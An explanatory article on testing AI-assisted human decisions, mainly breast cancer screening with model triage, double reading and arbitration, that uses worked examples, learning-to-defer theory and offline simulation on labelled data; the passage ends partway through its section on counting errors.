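# Testing AI-assisted human decisions by simulation on labelled data before deployment

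## How a model is used to decide which cases people examine

Hospitals, banks, public agencies and other organisations that make many similar decisions often use a machine-learning model to choose which cases a person examines. The model gives every case a score, and a routing rule uses that score to assign the decision to the model alone, one person, or several people. The people affected receive only the final decision, and its quality and cost depend on the model, the routing rule and the human decision-makers together. This combined result is the system performance, which can differ a good deal from the accuracy of the model alone.

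Most of the evidence on using models to decide which cases people examine comes from breast cancer screening. Screening programmes hold the images, the readers' decisions and the diagnoses that followed, often for hundreds of thousands of women. Some programmes have since put models into daily use.

### One service, 1,000 mammograms

Suppose a screening service takes mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) of 1,000 women, ten of whom have cancer. A model scores each mammogram from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more suspicious images. The routing rule clears every woman who scores below 20 without anyone looking at her images, and sends the rest to a radiologist. Six hundred women score below 20, and one of them has cancer. The radiologist reads the mammograms of the other 400, which are the referred cases, and calls back 40 women for further tests, eight of whom have cancer. The radiologist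 misses one cancer among the referred cases, judging that mammogram to be normal.

Four measures describe how the whole system did.

| Measure | How to count it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | women with cancer whom the system recalls, out of all women with cancer | 8 of 10, or 80% |
| Specificity | women without cancer whom the system clears, out of all women without cancer | 958 of 990, or 96.8% |
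| Recall rate | women called back for further tests, out of all women screened | 40 of 1,000, or 4% |
| Cancer detection rate | cancers found per 1,000 women screened | 8 |

(Machine-learning papers use "recall" as another name for sensitivity. In screening the word means calling a woman back, and it keeps that sense throughout.)

Testing the model alone would have given quite different figures. If every score of 20 or more counts as positive, the model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 60.5%. Calculating the system's sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 96.8% also requires knowing what the radiologist decides in the 400 referred cases.

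All of these measures require a label for each case, which is the recorded answer used to judge whether a decision is right or wrong. The example has ten labels of "cancer" and 990 of "no cancer". Real labels take years to collect and depend on a definition. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, counted a woman as positive if she received a cancer diagnosis within 39 months of the mammogram. This includes cancers found at the screening itself, interval cancers (those that cause symptoms before the next appointment) and cancers found at the next round. The choice of definition can greatly change the results. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google model on 115,973 women from five National Health Service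 (NHS) screening services. They measured a sensitivity of 54.1% with the 39-month label, and 91.3% when they counted only the cancers that screening had found at the time.

The score of 20 in the example is a threshold, which medical papers call an operating point. Raising it to 30 would clear more women without a human reading and save the radiologist time, at the risk of clearing more cancers too. A sensible threshold depends on what happens to the cases above it. In the Norwegian study *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, recalling every woman with the model's top score of 10, with no further human review, would produce a recall rate of around 10%, two to four times the programme's normal level. The same threshold might be acceptable for choosing which cases radiologists discuss. Under the national *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice*, English services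 should aim to find as many cancers as possible while recalling as few women as possible. High recall rates cause needless anxiety and fill the assessment clinics.

Capacity, meaning how many cases the available people can examine or how much time they have, also limits the choice. Kelly and colleagues used an average of 25 seconds for one radiologist's reading, a figure from an earlier British study. At that speed, the 400 referred cases take about 2 hours and 47 minutes. A radiologist with only two hours could read 288 of them, and the service would have to raise the threshold, find another reader or let a queue build up. Warren and colleagues cite a 30% shortfall of clinical radiologists in Britain, which the profession's own census expects to reach 40% by 2028.

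### Double reading and arbitration

The radiologist in the example works alone, as is usual in the United States. In most other countries that screen for breast cancer, two people read each mammogram. A second reader catches some cancers that the first overlooked, but also flags more healthy women. Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration*, say that using two readers with no further review increases cancer detection by 6% to 15% over a single reader, but also raises the recall rate.

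The usual way to bring the recall rate down again is arbitration, a further human review that settles the case, often by a pair or a small panel of readers. In the Northern Irish unit that Robinson and Johnston reviewed, readers disagreed about 815 women over two years. The consensus meetings recalled 312 of them, 40 of whom had cancer, and returned the other 503 to routine screening.

Some screening programmes send only disagreements to arbitration, so a woman whom both readers recall goes straight to an assessment clinic. Others arbitrate every recall, whether it came from one reader or both. At one of the five services that Kelly and colleagues studied, which arbitrated only disagreements, 32 of every 1,000 women went straight to clinic and 39 went to arbitration. If the service had arbitrated every recall, all 71 would have gone to arbitration. Across the five services, the three that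 arbitrated only disagreements sent between 2.7% and 3.9% of women to arbitration, and the two that arbitrated every recall sent 5.6% and 12.1%. German screening also arbitrates every recall. If either reader finds a mammogram suspicious, both readers and a head radiologist hold a consensus conference.

The custom also seems to affect how people read. Warren and colleagues compared two London centres, one that arbitrated disagreements and one that arbitrated every recall. They counted a woman as flagged if either reader wanted to recall her. Before arbitration, specificity was 93.6% at the first centre and 88.8% at the second. After arbitration, it was nearly the same at both (96.4% and 96.6%). Readers who know that a panel will check each recall presumably flag more freely. Anyone who reuses readers' recorded decisions on past cases, usually made before a model was in use, should therefore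 expect them to partly reflect the custom under which the readers worked.

Services also differ in whether the second reader can see the first reader's decision. A second reader who can is "unblinded", as at four of Kelly and colleagues' five services. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* suggests that unblinded second readers copy some of the first reader's recalls. Where only disagreements go to arbitration, the panel never reviews a copied recall, so more healthy women are sent to clinic. A model that reads the images independently cannot copy the first reader, so it would probably disagree with the first reader more often than an equally accurate unblinded human reader does.

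### Referral, replacement and advice

Organisations combine models and people in many ways, but three arrangements cover nearly all the evidence.

In referral, the model decides the cases on which it is confident and sends the rest to a person. The example of the 1,000 mammograms uses one threshold. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) used two in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. Mammograms scoring below the lower threshold count as normal, those scoring above the upper one count as suspicious, and a radiologist decides those in between. To choose the thresholds, they computed the combined sensitivity and specificity of the model and radiologist for different pairs, and looked for a pair that raised sensitivity as far as possible above the radiologist's own without lowering specificity. In a more cautious variant, a person reads every mammogram,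 and the model's score determines only whether a second person reads it too.

Warren and colleagues examined replacement, in which the model takes the place of one of the two human readers. The first human reader and the model each judge the mammogram, and the centre follows its usual practice in deciding whether to send the case to arbitration, where people make the final decision. The model they tested excluded 8.7% of the women because it could not process their mammograms, for example because they had breast implants or had more or fewer than the standard four images. In practice, these women would still need two human readers, so a routing rule also has to cover cases that the model cannot score.

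When a model only advises, it supplies information and a person decides every case. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied such a system at 12 German sites in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The software tagged the least suspicious mammograms as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For the most suspicious ones, it displayed an alert with the suspicious region marked, but only after the radiologist had called the mammogram unsuspicious. The radiologist could accept or reject the alert. The software came from the same company as Leibig and colleagues' model and also sorted mammograms into two confident groups with an uncertain one between them, but here radiologists read the mammograms in all three groups.

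Referral allocates human effort directly, because the model's score determines who examines each case. Replacement allocates it indirectly. It saves one human reading on every case the model can process, but some of the time saved goes to arbitration, which takes much longer (Kelly and colleagues used 132 seconds, against 25 for a single reading). The model's threshold determines how many extra disagreements arise, and therefore how much time is saved overall.

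Advice does not strictly allocate cases, since the same people decide the same cases as before, but it may still shift their attention. Eisemann and colleagues recorded a median reading time of 16 seconds for mammograms tagged "normal", 30 seconds for those without a tag and 99 seconds for those in the highly suspicious group. Part of this difference must come from the mammograms themselves, because plainly normal images are quicker to read with or without a tag. The study could not measure reading times without the software.

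### Training, threshold-setting and test data

A developer needs three separate sets of labelled cases. The developer trains the model on the first set, chooses the threshold or thresholds on the second without changing the model, and runs the test on the third. The third set is called held-out data because it was not used for training or for choosing thresholds. A threshold chosen because it did well on certain cases will look better on those cases than on new ones, for the same reason that a model does well on its own training examples. Machine-learning researchers call the second set "validation" data, whereas in medicine a validation study usually means the final test.

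Leibig and colleagues assigned 70% of the women from six German screening sites to training, 15% to threshold-setting and 15% to testing. Their collection held about 1.19 million examinations of some 453,000 women, an average of 2.6 each, so splitting by mammogram instead would have put earlier images of the test women's breasts into the training data. They also kept two further sites entirely for testing, in case the model had learned peculiarities of the first six.

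Warren and colleagues tested a model that its developers had trained on data from 76,142 women. The developers then set a separate threshold for each of the two London centres, using 10,000 cases from that centre, as they would before a real installation. The researchers tested the model on data from 25,000 women per centre, after removing anyone whose images had been used to train it or set the thresholds.

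Held-out data must also resemble the cases the system will be used on. Because cancers are rare, researchers often add extra ones to a test set to estimate sensitivity more precisely. Almost 8% of the examinations in Leibig and colleagues' six-site test set showed cancer, whereas Eisemann and colleagues found it in about 0.6% of women screened. A recall rate or workload computed directly from a test set with so many cancers would be much too high, so Leibig and colleagues weighted each type of case to match its share in the German screening population.

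### What can be learned before any live case

A model that does well on held-out data still needs testing in practice, as in a trial now under way in Britain. EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026, as Zhang (2026) reported in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. It compares current double reading with using a model in place of the second reader and with using a model to triage cases, according to its ISRCTN registration, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*. At least one radiologist will still read every mammogram. The organisers plan to include 660,000 women at 30 centres, according to the University of Warwick's *EDITH* page. In the university's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026), they tell these women that the AI has already proved as accurate as a human at finding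 cancer in a mammogram. They now want to find out how well it can support the screening programme.

Few organisations can run a trial of that size, and none can run one for every threshold and routing rule it might consider. Offline simulation is the main way to assess the whole system before the model is used on live cases. It takes past cases with labels and recorded decisions, applies the routing rule to them, and gives each case the decision of the person or model the rule would have chosen. Counting the errors and the human readings then gives an estimate of the system's performance.

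The estimate assumes that people would make the same decisions with the model in use as they did in the recorded data. Leibig and colleagues accepted the model's confident classifications and used the radiologist's original decision for every other case, and they noted that they therefore needed no hypothesis about how radiologists and the model interact. This simplification is fairly natural for referral, where the radiologist need never see the model's output. It is harder to defend for replacement, because an arbitration panel has to weigh a colleague's opinion against the model's, a choice that the panels behind the recorded decisions never faced. Warren and colleagues thought this difference serious enough to bring 22 readers back to arbitrate 8,732 cases afresh.

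## Theory: why a more accurate model can give a worse system

A model's accuracy is the share of all cases on which its answer matches the label. When a routing rule sends some of those cases to people, their decisions replace the model's answers. A model can therefore become more accurate by improving only on the cases people decide, which does not improve the system.

### The errors of the whole system

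Call the cases that the model decides alone the kept cases. Then:

system errors = model errors on kept cases + human errors on referred cases

In the earlier example of 1,000 mammograms, the model made one error on the cases it kept and the radiologist made 33 on those it referred, so the system made 34 errors. The model alone would have made 392, mostly by flagging healthy women whom the radiologist cleared.

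Human time has a cost as well:

system cost = (system errors × cost of an error) + (referred cases × cost of a human decision)

When one kind of error does more harm than another, each kind needs its own weight. For example, a missed cancer does more harm than a needless recall.

Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, write the first sum as an average over cases:

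L(π, m) = E[(1 − π(x)) · ℓ(m(x), y) + π(x) · ℓ(h, y)]

Here x is the information about a case, y is its label, m(x) is the model's answer and h is the human's. The routing rule π(x) is 0 when the model decides and 1 when a person does. The loss ℓ measures how bad an answer is. In the simplest version, it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. People can take at most a share b of the cases, so E[π(x)] ≤ b.

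The human term must be computed from individual people's answers. Okati and colleagues prove that, under squared error, replacing an individual expert's answer h with the experts' average answer biases the estimate. Averaging removes the disagreement among experts, so it understates a single expert's error.

The best routing rule can also be derived for any given model. It compares the model's expected loss on each case with the human's, refers to people the cases where the model's loss exceeds theirs by the most, and stops when capacity runs out or when people would no longer do better. A case on which the model is unsure should stay with the model if people would do even worse on it. In practice nobody knows the expected human loss on a new case, so many routing rules refer the cases on which the model is least confident.

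Accuracy alone therefore doesn't measure which cases the model gets wrong, whether its confidence is lower on those cases, how well people do on them, or how many cases people can handle.

### Two models and 200 human decisions

Suppose a service has 1,000 cases and its staff can review 200 of them. It must choose between two models, and it would refer to staff the 200 cases on which the chosen model is least confident. Model A makes 80 errors, spread evenly across all levels of confidence. Model B makes 100 errors, but 80 of them are in the 200 cases it would refer. Staff are right on 90% of the cases they review.

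| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of the model alone, on all 1,000 cases | 80 | 100 |
| Model errors among the 200 referred cases | 16 | 80 |
| Model errors on the 800 kept cases | 64 | 20 |
| Human errors on the 200 referred cases | 20 | 20 |
| System errors | 84 | 40 |

Model B is less accurate, yet its system makes fewer than half as many errors.

Referring cases to people makes model A's results slightly worse, since A alone would make only 80 errors. A would have been right on 92% of the cases it refers, and people are right on 90% of them. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) gives the general condition that referring a group of cases raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate on that group than the model. Model B would be right on only 60% of the cases it refers, and people are much more accurate than that. A service with model A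 would do best to refer nothing, but it would still make 80 errors, twice as many as the system with model B.

All this assumes that people are 90% accurate on both sets of referred cases. Model B refers the cases that are hard for it, and these may be hard for people too. B makes 44 fewer errors than A on the kept cases, so the two systems tie if people make 44 more errors on B's referred cases than on A's. That would be 64 errors in 200, an accuracy of 68%, and below that A's system is better. B's system makes fewer errors than model A working alone only if people are more than 70% accurate on B's referred cases. Between 60% and 70%, people still improve on B working alone, but the service would make fewer errors using A without human review.

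Referral capacity can also reverse which system is better. Suppose B's 80 errors lie evenly within its 200 least confident cases. Each referral then removes 0.4 model errors on average and adds 0.1 human errors, a net reduction of 0.3 errors. With capacity for 66 referrals, B's system makes slightly more than 80 errors, so A alone is better. With 67 or more, B's system is better.

Human time also matters. B's full system avoids 40 of the errors that A would make alone, but it needs 200 human decisions to do so, or five for each error avoided. If avoiding an error is worth less than the time five human decisions take, A alone is the better choice. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral* weighs the benefit of each referral against the reviewer's time and the expected harm from the reviewer's own mistakes. Its rule refers the cases with the largest expected net benefit first and stops when that benefit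 reaches zero, even if reviewers have time left.

Treating the penalty per referral and human accuracy as constant is a simplification. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models the reviewers as a queue, so the penalty for another referral is higher when many cases are already waiting. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a reviewer's accuracy as rising with practice and then falling with fatigue. In both models, the value of each referral depends on how many there are.

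### Whether confidence finds the errors

Model B's system does well because B's confidence is low where B is wrong. This property is easy to confuse with calibration. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) defines a model as calibrated if, for every value of t, it is right on a share t of the cases where its confidence is t. For example, a calibrated model is right on 80% of the cases where its confidence is 0.8.

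Choosing which cases to refer requires good ranking, meaning that the model's wrong answers get lower confidence than its right ones. A model that is right on 92% of cases and gives every case a confidence of 0.92 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores are no help in finding its errors. A model that gives 0.99 to all its right answers and 0.98 to all its wrong ones is poorly calibrated but ranks them perfectly.

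Developers often recalibrate a model after training by adjusting its confidence scores. Many standard methods change the scores but keep their order. A service that refers its 200 least confident cases would therefore refer the same 200 after recalibration, and its system would make the same errors. Recalibration matters when a service instead refers every case below a fixed confidence threshold, such as 0.75, because different cases may then fall below it.

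Rabanser and Papernot compare each model with an ideal one that has the same accuracy and a perfect ranking. If a model is right on a share a of all cases and keeps a share c of them, the ideal accuracy on the kept cases is 100% when c is no larger than a, and a/c otherwise. Models A and B both keep 80% of cases, and with a perfect ranking both would be right on every case they keep. Model A is right on 92% of its kept cases and model B on 97.5%, so they fall short of the ideal by 8 and 2.5 points.

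Causes of such a shortfall include labels that nobody could predict from the available information, a model too simple for the task, and a poor ranking of the cases. Rabanser and Papernot tested remedies on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. Temperature scaling, the most widely used recalibration method, improved calibration but barely reduced the shortfall. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reduced it most, because this changes the ranking.

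The shortfall also grew when the test data differed from the training data. One of the tests used a cancer-detection dataset whose test images came from a different hospital system. A ranking that works on one hospital's held-out data may therefore fail at another hospital, even if the routing rule and the people are the same.

Medical models may be especially weak at choosing which cases to refer. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites two studies from the same year for the claim that medical models' abstentions are nearly unrelated to their accuracy, and that they rarely abstain where it matters clinically. It also cites evidence that a small average calibration error can hide large errors for rare conditions. If these claims are right, many medical models would resemble model A, whose referrals are no better than a random sample.

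### Training a model for the cases it keeps

If the model's answers count only on kept cases, a developer could train it with those cases in mind. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* In their setup, a person sees the model's answer and confidence, then either accepts the answer or solves the case without it. A right decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses β points. Solving the case deducts a further λ points for time and effort.

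| | Right decision | Wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the model's answer | 1 | −β |
| Solve the case oneself | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

Let p be the model's confidence and a the person's accuracy when solving. If the person takes p to be the true chance that the model is right, accepting has an expected payoff of p − (1 − p)β. Solving has an expected payoff of a − (1 − a)β − λ. Accepting is at least as good when

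p ≥ a − λ/(1 + β)

With a perfectly accurate person, β = 1 and λ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75. If the person is right only 80% of the time, it falls to 0.55, because checking still takes effort but achieves less. If the person is perfect and a mistake loses 5 points, it rises to about 0.92. The threshold therefore depends on the people and the stakes, which can't be determined by testing the model. It also assumes that p is calibrated, since the person compares p with a fixed number.

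Ordinary training rewards a model for assigning high probability to the right answer in every case. Bansal and colleagues instead trained models to maximise the team's expected payoff. When the model's confidence is below the threshold, the payoff depends only on the person, so the model's accuracy in those cases doesn't affect it. The retrained models were typically less accurate in uncertain cases but made more predictions that were both confident and correct in the others.

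They compared ordinary training with team training for two types of model on two artificial datasets and four real ones (German consumer credit, American credit risk, reoffending and deaths in hospital), making 12 comparisons. Team training raised expected utility, the payoff computed from the model's own probabilities, in ten of them. It lowered empirical utility, the payoff from counting which final decisions were right, in nine, including all eight on real datasets. For the simpler model predicting deaths in hospital, expected utility rose from 0.694 to 0.760 while empirical utility fell from 0.800 to 0.765.

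The two measures can diverge because expected utility increases with the model's confidence in accepted answers. With β = 1, an accepted answer that is correct scores 1 point in empirical utility whatever the model's confidence, but in expected utility it scores 0.6 if the confidence was 0.8 and 0.9 if it was 0.95. A model can therefore raise the team's expected utility by becoming more confident in answers it already got right. On the American credit data, the simpler model learned to be uncertain about every case, so the person decided them all. Expected utility rose from 0.487 to 0.500, the payoff of a perfect person working alone. Empirical utility fell from 0.575 to 0.500, so by that measure retraining removed the benefit the model had provided.

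Bansal and colleagues checked whether the mismatch arose because training had failed to find the best models. They reduced the datasets to two features and searched exhaustively, and the mismatch remained. When they searched directly for the highest empirical utility, they beat the ordinary models on some datasets, but the gains on real data were tiny, at 0.005 for hospital deaths and 0.007 for reoffending. On the two credit datasets the result was slightly worse than ordinary training because the search had overfitted. These experiments are good evidence that the most accurate model need not be the best teammate, but weak evidence that developers can gain much by training for the team. They also involved no people. The calculation assumes a person who is rational, equally accurate on every case and fully trusting of the model's confidence.

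Okati and colleagues give a mathematical condition under which a model trained for full automation is suboptimal for a system that refers some cases to humans, even with the best possible routing rule for that model. Training adjusts the model's parameters until the gradients from all the training cases sum to zero. Each gradient is the direction in which changing the parameters would most affect the loss on that case. The condition is that the gradients from the referred cases do not sum to zero. The gradients from the kept cases then do not sum to zero either, so some change to the parameters would reduce the loss on the kept cases.

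Okati and colleagues give an artificial example with 72 cases that follow two different curves and a model that can fit only one. Fitted to all the cases and used alone, the model has an average loss of 0.0053. Adding the best routing rule for that model reduces the loss to 0.0020, because people take over where the model fits badly. Training the model together with its routing rule reduces the loss to 0.0009. This new model is very accurate in some regions and very inaccurate in others, and its rule sends the cases in the inaccurate regions to people. Combining the new model with the old rule gives a loss of 0.0031, which is worse than the 0.0020 from the old model with the old rule. An organisation that replaces its model but keeps its old thresholds could also end up with a worse system.

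The joint method made fewer test errors than four alternatives, including an earlier rule from Raghu and colleagues, on 24,783 tweets sorted by whether they contained hate speech and on 10,000 galaxy images. The error was lowest when people could take up to 80% of the tweets and up to 60% of the galaxies. Few organisations could have people decide that many cases. The labelling also favoured people, because each label was the most common answer among the same annotators whose answers were used as the human decisions.

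*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) considers a person who decides whether to hand a task to a model without seeing its answer. It proves that the best model for this arrangement can outperform the best standalone model by an arbitrarily large factor. In its example, travellers never use a flight-booking agent for business trips, because too much depends on company rules that the agent cannot see. The developer should then optimise the agent for personal trips, even if it gets worse at business ones. The proof shows that a large gap is possible, but the gap in an actual service depends on which cases people hand over.

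A decision-maker may also have private information but not fully share the organisation's aims. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) shows that, in this setting, requiring the most accurate prediction possible can lead to strictly worse decisions than using no algorithm.

### Unused capacity, crowding out and the AUC

So far we have assumed that every referred case reaches a person. In many services, however, a model only raises an alert that staff may or may not act on, and other requests compete for the same staff. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) models this situation and measures system efficacy, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the number of people who need a service and receive it.

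In their example, 100 people might request a service with capacity for 20. Each person has a 10% chance of requesting it unprompted and a 60% chance after the model flags them. Their true probabilities of needing the service are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model ranks everyone perfectly. When requests exceed capacity, the service chooses among them at random. The last column follows from these assumptions.

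| Share of people flagged | Expected requests | Requests served | People in need served |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 15 | 9.75 |
| 20% | 20 | 20 | 14.0 |
| 30% | 25 | 20 | 14.2 |
| 40% | 30 | 20 | 14.0 |

Flagging 10% leaves five places empty. Flagging 20% fills every place, but eight of the 20 requests come from people the model did not flag, whose average probability of need is only 0.4. These requests crowd out more urgent ones, an effect Chan and colleagues call cannibalization. Flagging 30% produces more requests than the service can meet, but serves slightly more people in need because flagged people get a larger share of the places. At 40%, less urgent flagged people begin to crowd out more urgent ones.

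Chan and colleagues prove that, in a large system of this kind, the best threshold is the lower of two values. The first produces just enough requests to fill the capacity, and the second maximises the average need of the people who make requests. A threshold that a developer chooses for its sensitivity and specificity stays fixed while capacity and behaviour vary, so it will match the best one only by coincidence.

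The same reasoning applies to choosing between models. Developers often compare models by the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots sensitivity against the share of negatives wrongly flagged, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A useless model has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. Chan and colleagues show that the AUC, after rescaling, is also the model's average sensitivity over every share of people a service could flag, from nobody to everybody.

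A service with limited staff uses only a small part of that range. If two models' curves cross, one may have the larger total area while the other finds more positive cases at the thresholds the service will use. Chan and colleagues therefore propose an Operational AUC, which is a model's average system efficacy (up to a constant) over the capacity levels that a service expects, using the model's best threshold at each level. Unlike the ordinary AUC, it requires an estimate of how often people respond with and without an alert.

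The researchers tested the idea on records of 85,160 stays at the NewYork-Presbyterian hospital group. The task was to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within the next eight hours. They used a commercial model from the records company Epic, with an AUC of 0.826, and a model they had trained themselves, with an AUC of 0.806. In the simulation, a physician assistant covers 200 patients per shift and can check between 10 and 100 of them. An alert raises the chance of a check from 10% to 60%.

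When the assistant could check only 10 to 30 patients, the model with the lower AUC found more of the sepsis cases in time. With each model at its own best threshold, its system efficacy was 13.1% higher on average and 22.8% higher at most. At those capacities, the best thresholds flagged only about 5% to 10% of patients, and the researchers' model was more sensitive in part of that range. Operational AUC ranked the models correctly, at 0.39 against 0.34. The choice of threshold mattered even more than the choice of model. Fixed thresholds that flagged the top 20% or 40% of patients lost up to 40% of the achievable efficacy.

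The patients' scores and outcomes in this simulation are real, but the human behaviour is assumed. The figures of 10% and 60% came from discussion with a clinical collaborator, and the simulation used no recorded decisions by physician assistants. The result also depends on the assistant choosing among requests at random. If the assistant always took the highest scores first, low-scoring requests could no longer crowd out high-scoring ones.

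Crowding out also disappears when people see only the cases that the routing rule sends them, as in the example of the 1,000 mammograms. The best threshold is then the one that fills the radiologist's time with the highest-scoring cases. An arbitration panel is closer to the sepsis example, because cases flagged by a human reader and cases flagged by the model share the same limited meeting time.

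Accuracy figures have also misled organisations in practice. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers usually benchmark decision systems for predictive accuracy, and that some systems with good accuracy on their training data still fail to improve outcomes. It cites an outside evaluation in which Epic's sepsis model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital patients. That many alerts can take staff attention away from other patients who need it.

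### When accuracy picks the right model

These examples show that ranking systems by model accuracy can give the wrong order, but not how often it does. In some common situations, the more accurate model is the safe choice.

A large lead in accuracy can be enough to choose between two models without any data on people, because each case referred to a person can remove at most one error. Suppose model A makes 80 errors, model B makes 100, and people can take only 15 cases. B's system will make at least 85 errors, more than A makes alone, even if every referred case is an error and people correct them all. In general, a model with human help cannot match a rival working alone if it makes more extra errors than the number of cases people can take.

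The more accurate model also gives the better system when it makes fewer errors on the kept cases at every threshold in use, and people do at least as well on the cases it refers as on those the other model refers. Neither term of the system-error formula is then higher for the more accurate model. For alerts, the equivalent condition is that one model is more sensitive at every share of people the service might flag. Its curve can be lower at thresholds that nobody will use.

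The conflict in training shrinks as models become more flexible. Okati and colleagues' artificial model could fit only one of two curves, so it had to do poorly on some cases. A model that could give the best possible answer for each case separately would not have to do worse on some cases to do better on others. On one of Bansal and colleagues' artificial datasets, the more flexible model was already 100% accurate, and training it for the team did not reduce its accuracy.

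*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) gives the most direct test of whether accuracy and good confidence conflict. It covers 84 models that classify photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, into 1,000 categories. At first the results seemed to support the warning against accuracy. EfficientNet-V2-XL was right on 85.6% of images, but no confidence threshold brought its error rate on the kept images below about 5%. ViT-B/32-SAM was right on only 73.7%, but had an error rate of 2% on the 36.2% of images where it was most confident. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023), which covers 523 ImageNet models, also found that EfficientNet-V2-XL could not reach 95% accuracy on kept images at any threshold, while another model reached 99% when it kept 47% of all images.

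Cattelan and Silva then changed how they calculated confidence, without retraining any model. They rescaled each model's raw outputs, took the largest as the confidence, and tuned the rescaling on labelled images not used in the test. This improved 58 of the 84 models. EfficientNet-V2-XL could now keep 55.3% of images with a 2% error rate among them, well ahead of the less accurate ViT-B/32-SAM. Accuracy then almost entirely determined how well a model did on the images it kept, so much of the apparent conflict between accuracy and good confidence had come from a poor way of calculating confidence.

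A developer should therefore try to repair an accurate model's confidence before choosing a less accurate model. But this repair offers little for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to recall a woman, because it works largely by discounting the outputs for the many unlikely categories, and a yes-or-no decision has only two categories. Any sensible confidence score computed from two outputs depends on the gap between them, so all such scores rank the cases in the same order. A better ranking would have to come from other information, such as a second model.

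Cattelan and Silva's result also concerns only the first term of the system-error formula, the model's errors on the cases it keeps. Two equally accurate models with equally good rankings can still refer different cases, and people may find one set much harder than the other. Comparing the two systems therefore requires human decisions on the cases each model would refer.

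## How to simulate the system with recorded human decisions

A screening service that has always relied on human readers has a record of what a radiologist decided about every past mammogram, including those a model would now clear. An offline simulation uses these decisions in six steps.

1. Collect the model's score, the recorded decision and the label for each past case.
2. Choose the routing rule on a separate set of cases, including its thresholds and the number of cases that people can take.
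3. Go through the held-out cases one at a time. If the rule refers a case, enter the recorded decision as the system's decision. Otherwise enter the model's.
4. Count the errors of each kind, the referred cases and the human time.
5. Repeat the count for other thresholds.
6. Compare the results with those of people alone, the model alone, random referral and the best possible referral.

### Collecting decisions and choosing the rule

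The analyst gets the scores by running the model on the old cases. The recorded decisions should come from people who had not seen the model's output, and they must cover every case that the rule might refer. An organisation that already uses a routing rule lacks human decisions for the cases that the model keeps. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) shows that such an organisation can still estimate how much a person adds to accuracy, though only for cases near the threshold, by comparing accuracy just above and just below it. The cases in these two groups should be much alike, except that a person decided one group and the model decided the other. On four real datasets, many of these estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, possibly because the test sets were small.

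When datasets included all the decisions, Palomba and colleagues used 70% of each dataset for training, 10% for choosing thresholds and 20% for testing. To refer a fifth of cases to a person, for example, they ranked the threshold-setting cases by how much each seemed to need one, found the score that marked off the top fifth, and used that same score as the threshold for the test cases.

The share of test cases above that score will rarely be exactly a fifth, and it can be far off. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) reports that when models had learned which images to refer, small changes in their thresholds sometimes made the referral rate jump, in some cases to the point where the model referred every image. The analyst therefore has to check on the held-out cases that the number of referrals fits the available capacity.

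A rule with two thresholds has many more combinations to test. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, tried 30 values for each threshold, or 900 pairs, on 10,000 artificial cases. Their method discards every pair that would send people more cases than they can review, then picks the best of the rest. They assumed that the human reviewer never makes a mistake, so another referral could never do harm and a service would keep referring cases until it ran out of capacity. Recorded decisions include people's mistakes, so they can show that a service should stop referring cases earlier.

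### When nobody made the decision that the new system needs

Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, used 275,900 screening cases from Britain and Hungary to simulate replacing the second reader with a model. The model sometimes disagreed with the first reader in cases where the two human readers had agreed. The new system would send these cases to arbitration, but most had never gone to a panel. They therefore used the historical arbitration decision where one existed and the second reader's opinion where it did not.

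When no arbitration decision was recorded, the second reader had always agreed with the first, so this method always overrules the model. If both readers missed a cancer that the model flagged, it still counts as missed. A real panel might have recalled the woman, so the estimate of cancer detection is cautious. It might also have recalled some of the healthy women whom only the model flagged, so the estimated recall rate may be too low.

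*Workload reduction of digital breast tomosynthesis screening using artificial intelligence* simulates screening with tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography that takes longer to read. Radiologists would read the full scan only for higher-risk women, and a flat image computed from the scan for the others. Nobody had read such flat images in the Swedish trial that supplied the data, so the researchers substituted readings of ordinary mammograms from the same 14,772 women. The result is reliable only if radiologists do as well on the computed images as on ordinary mammograms.

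### Counting errors and hours

As before, the system's errors are the model's errors on the kept cases plus the human errors on the referred cases, but the human errors now come from the recorded decisions. A screening service would calculate this total separately for missed cancers and needless recalls.

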